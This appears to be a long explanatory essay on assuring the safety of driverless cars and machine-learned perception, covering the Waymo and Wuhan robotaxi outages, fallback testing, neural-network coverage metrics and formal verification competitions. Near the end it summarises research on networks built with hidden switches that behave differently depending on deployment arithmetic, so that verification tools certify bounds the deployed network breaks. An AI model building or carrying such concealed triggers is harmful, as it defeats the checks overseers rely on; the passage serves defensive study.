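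Fortune (2025) reports that Waymo's cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and that some blocked junctions. Waymo suspended the service until Sunday evening. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that so many sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. Its account doesn't give the number of cars that stopped or how long they waited.

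This can happen quickly. Suppose 30 human assistants can each answer two requests a minute, or 60 in total. At 50 requests a minute, most cars get an answer almost at once. At 90 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 every minute, so after 20 minutes 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes ten minutes to reach an assistant, even though nothing about the individual cars has changed.

So the missing evidence was about the wait for confirmation. Waymo says the confirmation procedure dates from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. Those outages showed that the procedure could handle a few requests at a time, which is weak evidence that it could handle an outage across a third of a city. The design may not count a pause for confirmation as a fallback, since the pause is meant to last only seconds, but a car that has waited ten minutes at a junction obstructs traffic as much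 as one that has broken down. Smith argues that a car arguably shouldn't be classified as level 4 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for help in a way no human driver would, because a level 4 system must deal with such situations itself. The car would belong at level 3, where a human has to be ready to take over.

He also noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. A blocked car can't move until the one in front does, so the assistants may need to clear particular cars first rather than answer requests in the order they arrive. This is hard to arrange if the system handles each car separately.

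Waymo's main correction is to send its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests for human confirmation, but it makes safety depend more on the car's own decisions. Even if all 7,000 crossings were safe, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the rate of unsafe crossings at about 1 in 2,300. A human confirmed some of those crossings, so they are weaker evidence about how safely the cars cross without confirmation.

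In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says that after a failed response to a blackout, regulators should require some proof that the cars will handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could take down the mobile network along with the traffic lights, and then no request from the cars would reach a human.

### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

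Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, may have come close to that situation. According to a police statement reported by TechNode (2026), Apollo Go cars stopped on major roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan from 20:57 on 31 March 2026. The police said that nobody was injured and that a preliminary investigation pointed to a system malfunction. A traffic officer quoted by Reuters said at least 100 cars were affected.

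Some robotaxis stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. In the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*, one passenger describes an on-screen message saying that the driving system had malfunctioned and staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger got out alone. Others were afraid to leave because traffic was passing on both sides. Local media cited by Reuters said some people were trapped for nearly two hours.

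The police did not explain what had malfunctioned. Unnamed experts told Internet Info Agency (2026) that the likely cause was a break in communications. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column published a hundred days later, states without giving a source that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. Both accounts also report rear-end collisions, which the police statement doesn't mention but which are compatible with there being no injuries.

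It is therefore uncertain what the cars' software had registered, and the remedy depends on it. If the cars had lost only their link, their cameras, brakes and steering presumably still worked, and the fix would be to let each car drive to the next exit. If the driving software itself had malfunctioned, stopping in the lane may have been the best action left, and the cars needed an independent backup that could get them off the road.

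Under either explanation, Baidu needed evidence that it was acceptable for a car to stop in a live lane of an elevated road at night. Research cited in Exponent's review of the Cruise crash indicates that drivers take about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard in the dark. A driver who then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 86 to 108 m to stop from 80 km/h, but only 33 to 44 m from 40 km/h. The same stop by a driverless car is therefore much more dangerous on a ring road than on a side street.

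The danger also grows the longer the car stands in the lane. If 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane, about 80 drivers have to notice the car in time during a five-minute stop, and 2,000 during a two-hour stop.

Stopping many cars at once lengthens the wait for a crew to clear them. Suppose each car in a fleet of 100 stops in its lane once in 2,000 hours, independently of the rest. On average, one car is stranded every 20 hours, and a crew can clear it in half an hour. If all the stops instead come from a shared service that fails once in 2,000 hours, the average number of stops per car is the same, but all 100 cars stop together, and ten crews working at the same pace need five hours to clear the road. Neither a record of stops per car or per mile nor tests on a single vehicle can distinguish between these two fleets.

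Chinese regulators responded to the scale of the Baidu outage. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that they suspended new level 4 permits, stopped companies from expanding or starting new tests, and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews.

### China's rule on losing contact

When the Wuhan cars stopped, China was already preparing its first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 driving systems. According to 凤凰网科技, the draft completed on 16 June 2026 covers this situation. When communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, the driving system must carry out a reasonable control strategy using its onboard systems, and may not leave the problem to remote assistance.

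The standard is no longer a draft. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) lists it as GB 44721-2026, issued on 30 July 2026. This is an unofficial guide whose compiler used language models and advises readers to check the official texts, but Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) confirms the release and that the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027. TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance but doesn't quote the clause, so the binding wording may differ from the draft's.

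As reported, the draft clause leaves open whether stopping in a live lane is a "reasonable" strategy. The standard's general requirement helps somewhat, because the system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. Such a driver would not stop in the middle of an elevated ring road because their phone lost its signal. The first approvals will show whether inspectors read the two requirements together.

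According to the same guide, Shanghai has required operators since 30 October 2026 to send staff to an immobilised driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes. An operator with ten crews and a hundred stopped cars could find that difficult, so compliance on a normal day is poor evidence that the operator would comply on a day like the one in Wuhan.

### Testing the fallback itself

Fault injection tests usually start with a working car and end once it has responded to the fault. Tests of a fallback need to start and end later. To cover the Cruise case, engineers could start with a dummy already against the bumper or under the floor, where the lidar can't detect it, and check that the car stays still. To cover the Wuhan case, the test would have to continue until someone has moved the stopped car and the passenger is somewhere safe.

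Engineers should then use the results to decide where the car may drive. If it can't reach an exit after losing its main driving system, they can add a backup that can, keep the car in the lane nearest the hard shoulder, or remove roads without a shoulder from its operating domain. Averaging the risk over the whole city would hide the few kilometres where the fallback is unacceptable.

Companies can simulate a failure of the whole fleet by cutting every car's link at once and counting the blocked junctions. They can also limit the size of such failures, for instance by installing new software on a few cars at a time or using more than one mobile network. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley want emergency plans to assume that communications are lost while assistants and recovery crews are overwhelmed. They also want to involve local officials, who often know the most about the streets and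 have the least authority over the cars.

### Stopping as the default

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that developers generally program driverless cars to stop when the software is uncertain. This makes sense because stopping requires less of a damaged system than any other action, and engineers can test braking far more thoroughly than decisions in traffic. A stationary car adds no energy to a collision, and it gives a human time to look. Stopping also limits the harm from mistakes about the surroundings. If the Cruise car had stayed where it first stopped, its error about the side of the impact would have done far less harm.

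The objection to treating a stop as the safe state is that stopping moves the risk onto other people, such as the driver coming up behind, the passenger stepping out into traffic, or the patient in an ambulance that can't get through. Because a stop is always available, designers can also use it for every situation they haven't worked out, and false alarms then add more stops. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) proposes rethinking the minimal risk condition around interaction between the car and humans.

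Whether it is safer for a car with reduced sensors to stop in a live lane or drive on to the next exit depends on how long help takes to arrive. Suppose the stopped car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit in each minute, and driving on carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash. If help arrives in five minutes, stopping is half as risky as driving on. The risks are equal at ten minutes, and after two hours stopping is about twelve times as risky. These figures are invented, but an operator could estimate the real ones for each stretch of road, and a regulator could ask for them.

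On the evidence of these three cases, a car should stay where it is after hitting something its software can't account for, and should keep driving to a better place when it has lost only its link or a confirmation and can still drive safely. Both rules depend on telling the two situations apart. The Cruise car's software classified its collision as one after which it could drive on, although a person was underneath the car.

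## Why is the usual evidence hard to obtain for machine-learned components?

The Cruise car's cameras had the pedestrian's legs in view, but its software neither classified nor tracked them. Software that recognises people in images is almost always a learned component, because nobody knows how to write the rules for it by hand.

Engineers build a machine-learned component from examples. For a pedestrian detector, people draw a box around every pedestrian in a large set of images, and a training program adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, until the output mostly matches the boxes. Engineers then measure the network's accuracy on images not used in training. The code around the weights does little more than multiply and add. Techniques for checking conventional software still work well on that code, but they are much less useful on the weights,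 for several reasons.

### A task that nobody can specify

Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, explains that conventional verification needs a condition ψ and a requirement φ. Engineers then show that if ψ holds when the system starts, φ holds when it finishes. For the braking car, ψ could be "the gap is at least the stopping distance" and φ "the car stops before the obstacle". Goodloe calls a requirement this precise an *actionable specification*.

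Requirement-based testing, proof and run-time verification all need a specification, φ, of what the component should do. Nobody has one for "recognise a pedestrian". The definition "a figure with two legs, between 1 and 2 m tall" leaves out wheelchair users and crouching children, and it includes some statues. A run-time monitor can check whether an aircraft has stayed inside a geofence, but it can't check whether a classifier was right to call something a bluebird.

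The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the training data as a machine-learned component's specification, and an incomplete one, because nobody can collect every possible input. Even a black-and-white image of 20 × 20 pixels has about 10¹²⁰ possible versions. For inputs not in the data, engineers have to assume that similar inputs should get similar outputs. The specification can also be wrong, because the people who label the images sometimes miss a pedestrian.

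As a partial check, the National Academies suggest having several teams write the data requirements independently. If they largely agree, that is some evidence that the requirements are right, although all the teams could have missed the same thing.

### Weights that match no requirement

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, requires engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. If a hand-written braking program stops a car too late on wet roads, an engineer can find the line of code that sets the friction value. A machine-learned pedestrian detector has no line of code for recognizing wheelchair users, because training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the total error.

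Tracing also exposes code that does something nobody asked for. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. In a hand-written program, a reviewer would have noticed the rule "if the background is white, answer bear". Testing on held-back images can't reveal the problem if the bears in them are also standing in snow. Engineers can swap the backgrounds and test again, but they have to suspect the background first.

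Goodloe doubts that tools for explaining a network's decisions add much to assurance, though they help with debugging and accident investigation. The National Academies want such tools for finding shortcuts like the snow. Both positions are reasonable. An explanation that points to the snow proves a fault, but sensible explanations for a hundred images don't show that the network has no other shortcuts.

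### Activating every neuron

Structural coverage is a weak measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because the code has few branches and a handful of images can execute nearly all of it. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. This measure is finer than line coverage. In three networks that classify handwritten digits, a full set of 10,000 test images activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) reviews the many variants proposed since, including a counterpart to the condition tests in DO-178C.

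A finer coverage measure is useful only if raising it finds more faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. They altered images to make the networks err while also increasing neuron coverage. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of mistakes found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

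Those tests used deliberately altered images. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) used natural images, with four datasets and five networks, and counted each group of similar misclassified images as one fault. Faults correlated with the variety of the images, measured by the volume that their features span, but not with coverage. However, a second neural network extracts those features, so the measure will miss any variety that this network doesn't represent.

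Some results favour coverage. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that test sets covering more of a network's "critical pathways" had higher failure rates in every network it examined. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that in earlier successes the search for altered images found the faults and coverage contributed little. Even a dependable correlation between coverage and failures would mainly help testers find faults. A regulator needs evidence that few faults remain after tests have reached full coverage without finding any, and none of these studies provides it.

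The newest criteria also have problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading one from 2023 that measures how widely neuron outputs spread. If two tests give outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, so adding tests can lower the score. The criterion's developers had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

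### Small changes to an image

A tester who finds that the braking program is right at 14 and 16 m/s can read the formula and conclude that it is right at 15. This kind of inference fails for image classifiers, because a change too small for a person to notice can alter the answer. Goodloe gives the usual definition of a network N that is robust around an image x₀:

N(x) = N(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ.

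One of the few actionable specifications for image classifiers is that every image within a distance δ of a given image gets the same label, which is why so many attempts at proof concentrate on it.

Attackers can exploit the weakness physically, for example with stickers. According to the National Academies' report, which covers the field up to the end of 2024, the best networks on RobustBench, a standard benchmark, still classified little more than 70% of images correctly under attack. Random noise rarely produces the worst possible change, so the danger is greatest when someone is trying to fool the system. But the weakness also means that a correct answer on one test image is poor evidence about the images closest to it.

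### Equal scores, different behaviour

Acceptance testing treats two versions as interchangeable if they pass the same tests equally well. For example, two detectors could both score 99.9% on 10,000 held-out images, each with one pedestrian, of which five show snow. Detector A could miss the pedestrian in all five snowy images and in five others, while detector B finds everyone in the snow and misses ten people elsewhere.

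Researchers call this *underspecification*, because the data and the score don't determine which detector training will produce. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) gives a formal version in which two models differ by at most a small tolerance on every performance measure, but by more than a set amount on some measure of behaviour.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used during training. Their classifiers for diabetic eye disease performed about equally well on ordinary test images, but their performance varied much more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

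*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found similar conflicts between medical models and noted that developers usually deploy one model without considering the equally good alternatives. Combining several models and withholding an answer when they disagree reduced the conflicts. Withholding an answer is more practical in a clinic, where a doctor can decide instead, than in a car that has one second to brake.

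### Roads that differ from the test set

A test score predicts field performance only if field conditions resemble the test set. In a week when 30% of the images show snow, detector A would miss about 30% of pedestrians, while detector B would miss about 0.07% if its five successes were not luck. Such a difference between test and field conditions is called *distribution shift*. It undermines statistical testing, including the 3/n bound, which assumes that test conditions match real use.

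The National Academies list three causes. The training data may have gaps, or may come from a simulator that differs from reality. The mix of cases may also change, which matters because training tends to reduce accuracy on rare cases to increase it on common ones. For example, a medical model trained at a university hospital may do worse at a hospital for military veterans.

Reporting accuracy separately for each condition helps. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, calls for evidence on every defined operating scenario, using data that played no part in training. But if a component is tested on five snowy images and gets them all right, its error rate in snow could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 snowy images without a mistake, and 3,000 frames from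 one drive don't count as 3,000 independent tests. Reporting by condition also doesn't help with a condition that nobody thought to list.

Engineers could instead keep the car out of snow by restricting its operating domain. But the car then has to recognise snow, often with another learned component that makes errors too.

### Retraining

The National Academies conclude that systems in open environments need a continual process of detecting novelties (such as new kinds of vehicle on the roads), collecting data and retraining. Each round of retraining can invalidate earlier evidence.

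When engineers change conventional software, they work out which functions the change could affect and repeat the relevant tests. Retraining a machine-learned component can change every weight, so they can't rule out an effect on any function. For example, engineers might retrain a detector with 2,000 additional images of electric scooters and find that its errors on 10,000 test images fall from ten to eight. The retrained detector may still make eight of the original errors, or it may make eight new ones, perhaps on wheelchair users whom the old detector always recognised.

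After a component is retrained, a computer can rerun every stored test overnight, so little test evidence is lost. Field experience is harder to replace. As with Waymo's successive releases, miles driven with the old weights are evidence about the new weights only if both versions behave alike, and the test score can't show that they do.

### From frame errors to crashes

Developers often report accuracy per image, but whether a car crashes depends on what its detector does over several seconds. If a pedestrian is always in view and every error is a miss, a detector with 99.9% accuracy running at 10 frames a second misses the pedestrian in 36 of the 36,000 frames in an hour. An isolated miss does little harm if the tracking software has stored the pedestrian's position from a tenth of a second earlier. But during ten consecutive misses, a car moving at 15 m/s travels 15 m without detecting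 the pedestrian.

If misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be (10⁻³)¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰, far below any safety target. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever causes one miss will probably cause the next. Let r be the probability that a miss follows a miss. The probability that ten given frames are all misses is then

10⁻³ × r⁹.

A pedestrian detector that is 99.9% accurate per frame and processes ten frames a second misses the pedestrian in about 36 frames an hour, whether or not the misses are independent. How long the misses last depends on r, the probability that a miss in one frame is followed by a miss in the next. If misses are independent, r is 0.001. If r is 0.9, the 36 misses arrive in about 3.6 runs an hour, and 39% of those runs last at least ten frames, so the car loses the pedestrian for a second or more about 1.4 times an hour.

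A single unusual object can be even worse. If one pedestrian in 10,000 looks like nothing in the training data and the detector misses that person in every frame, the overall error rate rises by only about 0.01 percentage points. A car that passes 100 pedestrians an hour will meet such a person about once in 100 hours. If one pedestrian in 1,000 steps into the car's path, a person the detector never sees will step into its path about once in 100,000 hours. That rate is 10,000 times the aviation target for catastrophic failures, and the figure of 10⁻³⁰ provides no evidence against such failures.

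Research on driving supports counting runs of missed detections instead of single misses. In a scenario in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. In the simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. Even a car with a poor detector could avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

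*The missing link* (2021) proposes a way to connect errors in single frames to sequences of errors in a safety argument. Engineers first define which sequences are hazardous, then use the patterns of error in single frames to derive a limit on how often each sequence occurs. Hazardous sequences can involve position errors as well as missed detections. If the estimated position of an oncoming car drifts by half a metre per frame, its estimated speed is wrong by 5 m/s, which could make a left turn look safe when it isn't. The formula that links frames to sequences can change with conditions such as rain, so engineers need evidence for each condition.

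### What the National Academies and NASA's analysis conclude

The National Academies illustrate the gap by comparing 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday images, with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ commonly expected of safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose because the ImageNet figure is per image, while targets such as aviation's are per hour. The 97.0% is also how often a 2019 model had the right label among its five best guesses. Its first guess was right about 84% of the time.

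The National Academies find that learned components don't yet meet the standards for safety-critical work, because their statistical methods give too little weight to rare events and can't guarantee steady performance in all conditions. No existing machine-learning method can close this gap alone, so engineers have to design systems that stay safe when the component errs, for example by adding radar and lidar. The components also need verified accuracy throughout the operating domain. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes committee member Thomas Dietterich on the underlying cultural difference between machine-learning researchers, who have concentrated on average accuracy, and safety engineers, who have concentrated on the worst case.

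In an analysis for NASA, Goodloe recommends concentrating on applications that have actionable specifications, such as ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Engineers know how to build such systems conventionally, so they can state what a learned version should do. For perception, where a large dataset is the only specification, Goodloe expects assurance to remain a basic research problem. One hope is to find mathematical properties of the data's overall shape that every correct network should satisfy.

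Taken strictly, this advice would keep learned perception out of safety-critical jobs for now. Goodloe allows one exception, when engineers can't specify the learned component but can specify safe operation through the rest of the system. This exception is close to the National Academies' position and to the idea behind run-time assurance.

### Human drivers and ordinary software

Human drivers share many of these weaknesses. Nobody can specify how a driver recognises a pedestrian or trace the ability to particular brain cells, and examiners license people after a short test. So a missing specification doesn't make a system unsafe. Waymo's cars rely on learned perception, and they crash less often than human drivers in the same areas.

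The comparison doesn't justify an equally short test for a machine, because the examiner relies on knowing a great deal about people. Someone who recognises pedestrians in summer will recognise them in snow, but detector A won't. Goodloe adds that licensing often requires a minimum age and years of apprenticeship, and that researchers don't understand what these contribute well enough to reproduce it in a machine. Drivers also differ in what they fail to recognise, but every car in a fleet may run the same weights, so if one car fails to recognise an object, all the others can fail too.

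Conventional software has similar problems. The Ariane 5 failure showed that written requirements can omit the conditions that matter, and Harel-Canada and colleagues cite evidence that code coverage may not correlate with fault detection. But engineers can sometimes use an unexecuted line of code to find a missing test or requirement, which they cannot do with an inactive neuron because it has no stated purpose.

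Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, distinguish difficulties that come from the task from those that come from the technique. A hand-written pedestrian detector would also face the difficulties of the task, since it would have no better specification and would meet the same strange objects. The difficulties of the technique include untraceable weights and behaviour that depends on random numbers in training. The reply is sound for the difficulties of the task but mostly fails for those of the technique.

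### Limits of principle and limits of practice

Some limits would remain no matter how good the methods became. A finite set of examples can't determine the right answer for every possible image, and no camera can see a child behind a parked van. The National Academies point out that engineers can't check before deployment whether the novel situations they tested are representative of those the system will encounter. These limits rule out a guarantee of perfect perception, but engineers can still get good evidence about a restricted operating domain.

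Much of the remaining difficulty comes from current practice. Dietterich says that developers often collect training data as a by-product of ordinary business, when they should collect it to cover the conditions in which the system will work. Kim and colleagues note that the field still lacks a comprehensive collection of real neural-network faults for comparing test methods. Developers could already report errors per encounter and per condition, and train several detectors to see where their outputs disagree.

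It is harder to tell whether two of the difficulties are limits of principle or of current methods. The National Academies consider it virtually impossible so far to trace weights to functions in the largest models, but nobody has proved that engineers can never do it. Goodloe cites strong evidence that image classifiers can be robust to attack or accurate, but not both. That would be a limit of principle if it held for every way of building a classifier, but the evidence so far comes from the kinds of network that people have tried.

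## What can be proved about a neural network?

A trained network is a fixed formula, however large, so engineers who can write down a requirement for it can try to prove that requirement. A verification tool for neural networks takes a network f, a region D of inputs and a set P of acceptable outputs, and tries to show that

f(x) is in P for every x in D.

For a learned braking controller, D could be "speed between 14 and 15 m/s, gap between 20 and 25 m" and P could be "a brake command of at least 5 m/s²". For an image classifier, D usually contains every image close to one given image, and P contains the outputs that assign that image's label.

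The tool can return a proof, return a counterexample (an input in D whose output is outside P), or run out of time without an answer. It is *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true, and *complete* if, given enough time, it can prove every true property.

### A network with two neurons

Many networks are built from ReLU neurons. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and let

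y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 1.5. A million random tests would find no violation, but they wouldn't cover every input.

Interval arithmetic covers every input by computing a range for each operation in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The same holds for the second, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 1.5, because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent, although their outputs can never both be positive.

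Splitting the region fixes this. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so y ≤ 1. Where x₂ ≥ x₁, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so again y ≤ 1. The two halves cover all inputs, which proves the requirement.

*Bound propagation* computes ranges layer by layer. If the bounds for a region are too weak, *branch-and-bound* splits the region and repeats bound propagation on each part.

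Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. If the tool replaces both neurons with this line, it gets

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and no split is needed. But linear bounds can also be too loose. For example, the output (x₁ + x₂ + y)/2 always equals the larger of the two inputs, so it never exceeds 1, but its linear bound is 1.5. After a split, the output in the half where x₁ ≥ x₂ is exactly x₁, which is at most 1.

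### Why the cost can explode

Any neuron whose input could be either positive or negative may need a split. With n such neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about a million for 20 neurons and 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Tools rarely have to check them all, because one split often settles several neurons, as it did above, and good bounds eliminate many regions early. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so probably no method is fast for every network.

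A tool can also split the ranges of the inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 smaller regions, but doing the same for the 3,072 numbers in a 32 × 32-pixel colour image gives 2³⁰⁷², so tools for image networks usually split on neurons instead.

### ACAS Xu, from days to two minutes

Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness result together with Reluplex, a tool they tested on a prototype of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLU neurons. It delays splitting a neuron into cases for as long as possible.

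The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Five inputs describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. Each of the five outputs is a score for one piece of advice, such as "weak left" or "clear of conflict", and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

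Reluplex proved most of the properties it was tried on, from a set of ten. It also found real violations. For example, one network should have either repeated "weak left" or declared the aircraft clear of conflict, but it could advise something else.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the running times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. The competition turned the networks and properties into 186 problems, each with a 116-second limit. Three tools solved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. A counterexample here is a case where the network's advice violates the property. Whether that advice would lead to a collision depends on what both aircraft do next.

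### How large a network can the tools handle?

The most recent competition took place in July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track, on networks ranging from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

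α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when it solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95%. Its results varied a lot between kinds of network:

| Problems (2025) | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
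| Image classifier, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Image classifier, VGG-16 | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows come from a second track and don't count towards the 95%.

The 95% figure includes the sentence classifiers, which supplied 1,080 of the 2,699 problems. Without them, the share solved falls to 92%. A problem also counts as solved if the property is disproved, and 1,082 of the 2,575 answers were counterexamples. The people who propose the problems choose them to be hard but feasible. For CIFAR-100, they removed the images that a basic method could already verify, which lowers the share solved. For the vision transformers, they cut the networks down to two or three layers and trained them partly with verification in mind. These networks classified images from ten classes correctly only about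 60% of the time.

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGG-16 problems. Some of these problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few neurons undecided. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

The models that companies now want to put in robots and cars are far larger than anything in the table. In the research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and 12 colleagues (2026) describe severe problems of scale and specification in applying formal verification directly to such models. They recommend concentrating proof on smaller components around the model.

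### Proofs of false statements

Verification tools have bugs too. SoundnessBench, a set of 50 problems in the 2025 competition, tests for them. Every problem has a counterexample, hidden where the usual searches tend to miss it, so any claimed proof is wrong. α,β-CROWN, whose developers also proposed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, claimed 12 proofs, and CORA claimed 18.

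Another tool, NNV, reported proofs of 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties, far more than any competitor. The organisers counted 19 of those proofs as wrong when they allowed a tolerance of one in a million in checking counterexamples. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees for large networks, which may explain the errors.

A regulator who receives a proof from one of these tools therefore needs evidence that the tool works correctly. Running several tools and comparing their answers helps, though tools that use the same bounding method may have the same bugs. A better solution is for the tool to write out each proof so that a small, separate program can check it. Kaulen and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition, but entrants don't have to do it yet.

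### A hundredth of a millimetre

For perception, most proofs concern robustness around known images, because nobody can write "a pedestrian is present" as a formula over pixels. In the vision-transformer problems, each pixel value may change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. A proof covers the enormous number of images within that distance of the original, but not the new images a car will take on future drives.

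Another set of problems, MetaRoom, makes the limit easy to see because it measures the region by how far the camera moves. The region covers camera shifts of around 0.01 mm or rotations of around 0.00025 degrees. In 2025 the tool PyRAT solved all 100 problems. A car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 m between frames of a camera running at ten frames a second, about 150,000 times the shift covered by the region.

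A proof of robustness also doesn't show that a network is accurate. For example, a network that outputs "empty road" for every input is perfectly robust. If a network labels an image of a pedestrian "empty road", a proof of robustness for that image shows that it gives the same wrong answer for every similar image.

These proofs can still be useful. If a change that no person could see alters a network's answer, engineers learn something about the network that an accuracy score would not show. They can also compare two networks by how many test images they can verify for each.

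### When the deployed network adds in a different order

Most of these proofs treat the network as a formula over exact numbers, but the computer in the car rounds, so the order of operations can change its result. For example, the usual 64-bit format can't represent 2⁵³ + 1, and the computer may round it to 2⁵³. Then (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ comes out as 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 comes out as 1.

Suppose a verification tool adds in the second order and proves that the output is exactly 1. The proof is correct for exact arithmetic, but if the deployed network adds in the first order, it outputs 0. Neural networks add up thousands of products, and graphics processors do many of these additions in parallel, so the order can change from one run to the next.

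In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed that an attacker can exploit this. A sum like the one above can work as a hidden switch, so that the network behaves normally when the sum equals 1 and gives different answers when it equals 0. They built networks with switches that react to features of the deployment environment, such as the order or precision of the arithmetic, and ran several well-known verification tools on them. Every tool they tested produced bounds that the deployed networks violated. They also proved that the problem affects interval arithmetic and related, more advanced methods in general. Verifying with more precise arithmetic doesn't help, because the tool still analyses the exact network and not the deployed one.

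The attacker must be able to choose the network's weights and must know a good deal about the hardware it will run on. This is a realistic worry for a company that buys trained networks from a supplier. In a network nobody has tampered with, rounding normally shifts the outputs very slightly, so it matters mainly when an output is close to the limit.

In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. For 2026, the organisers fixed the software version used for checking and required counterexamples to lie exactly inside the input region. If a counterexample's output now misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the reference computation also rounds.

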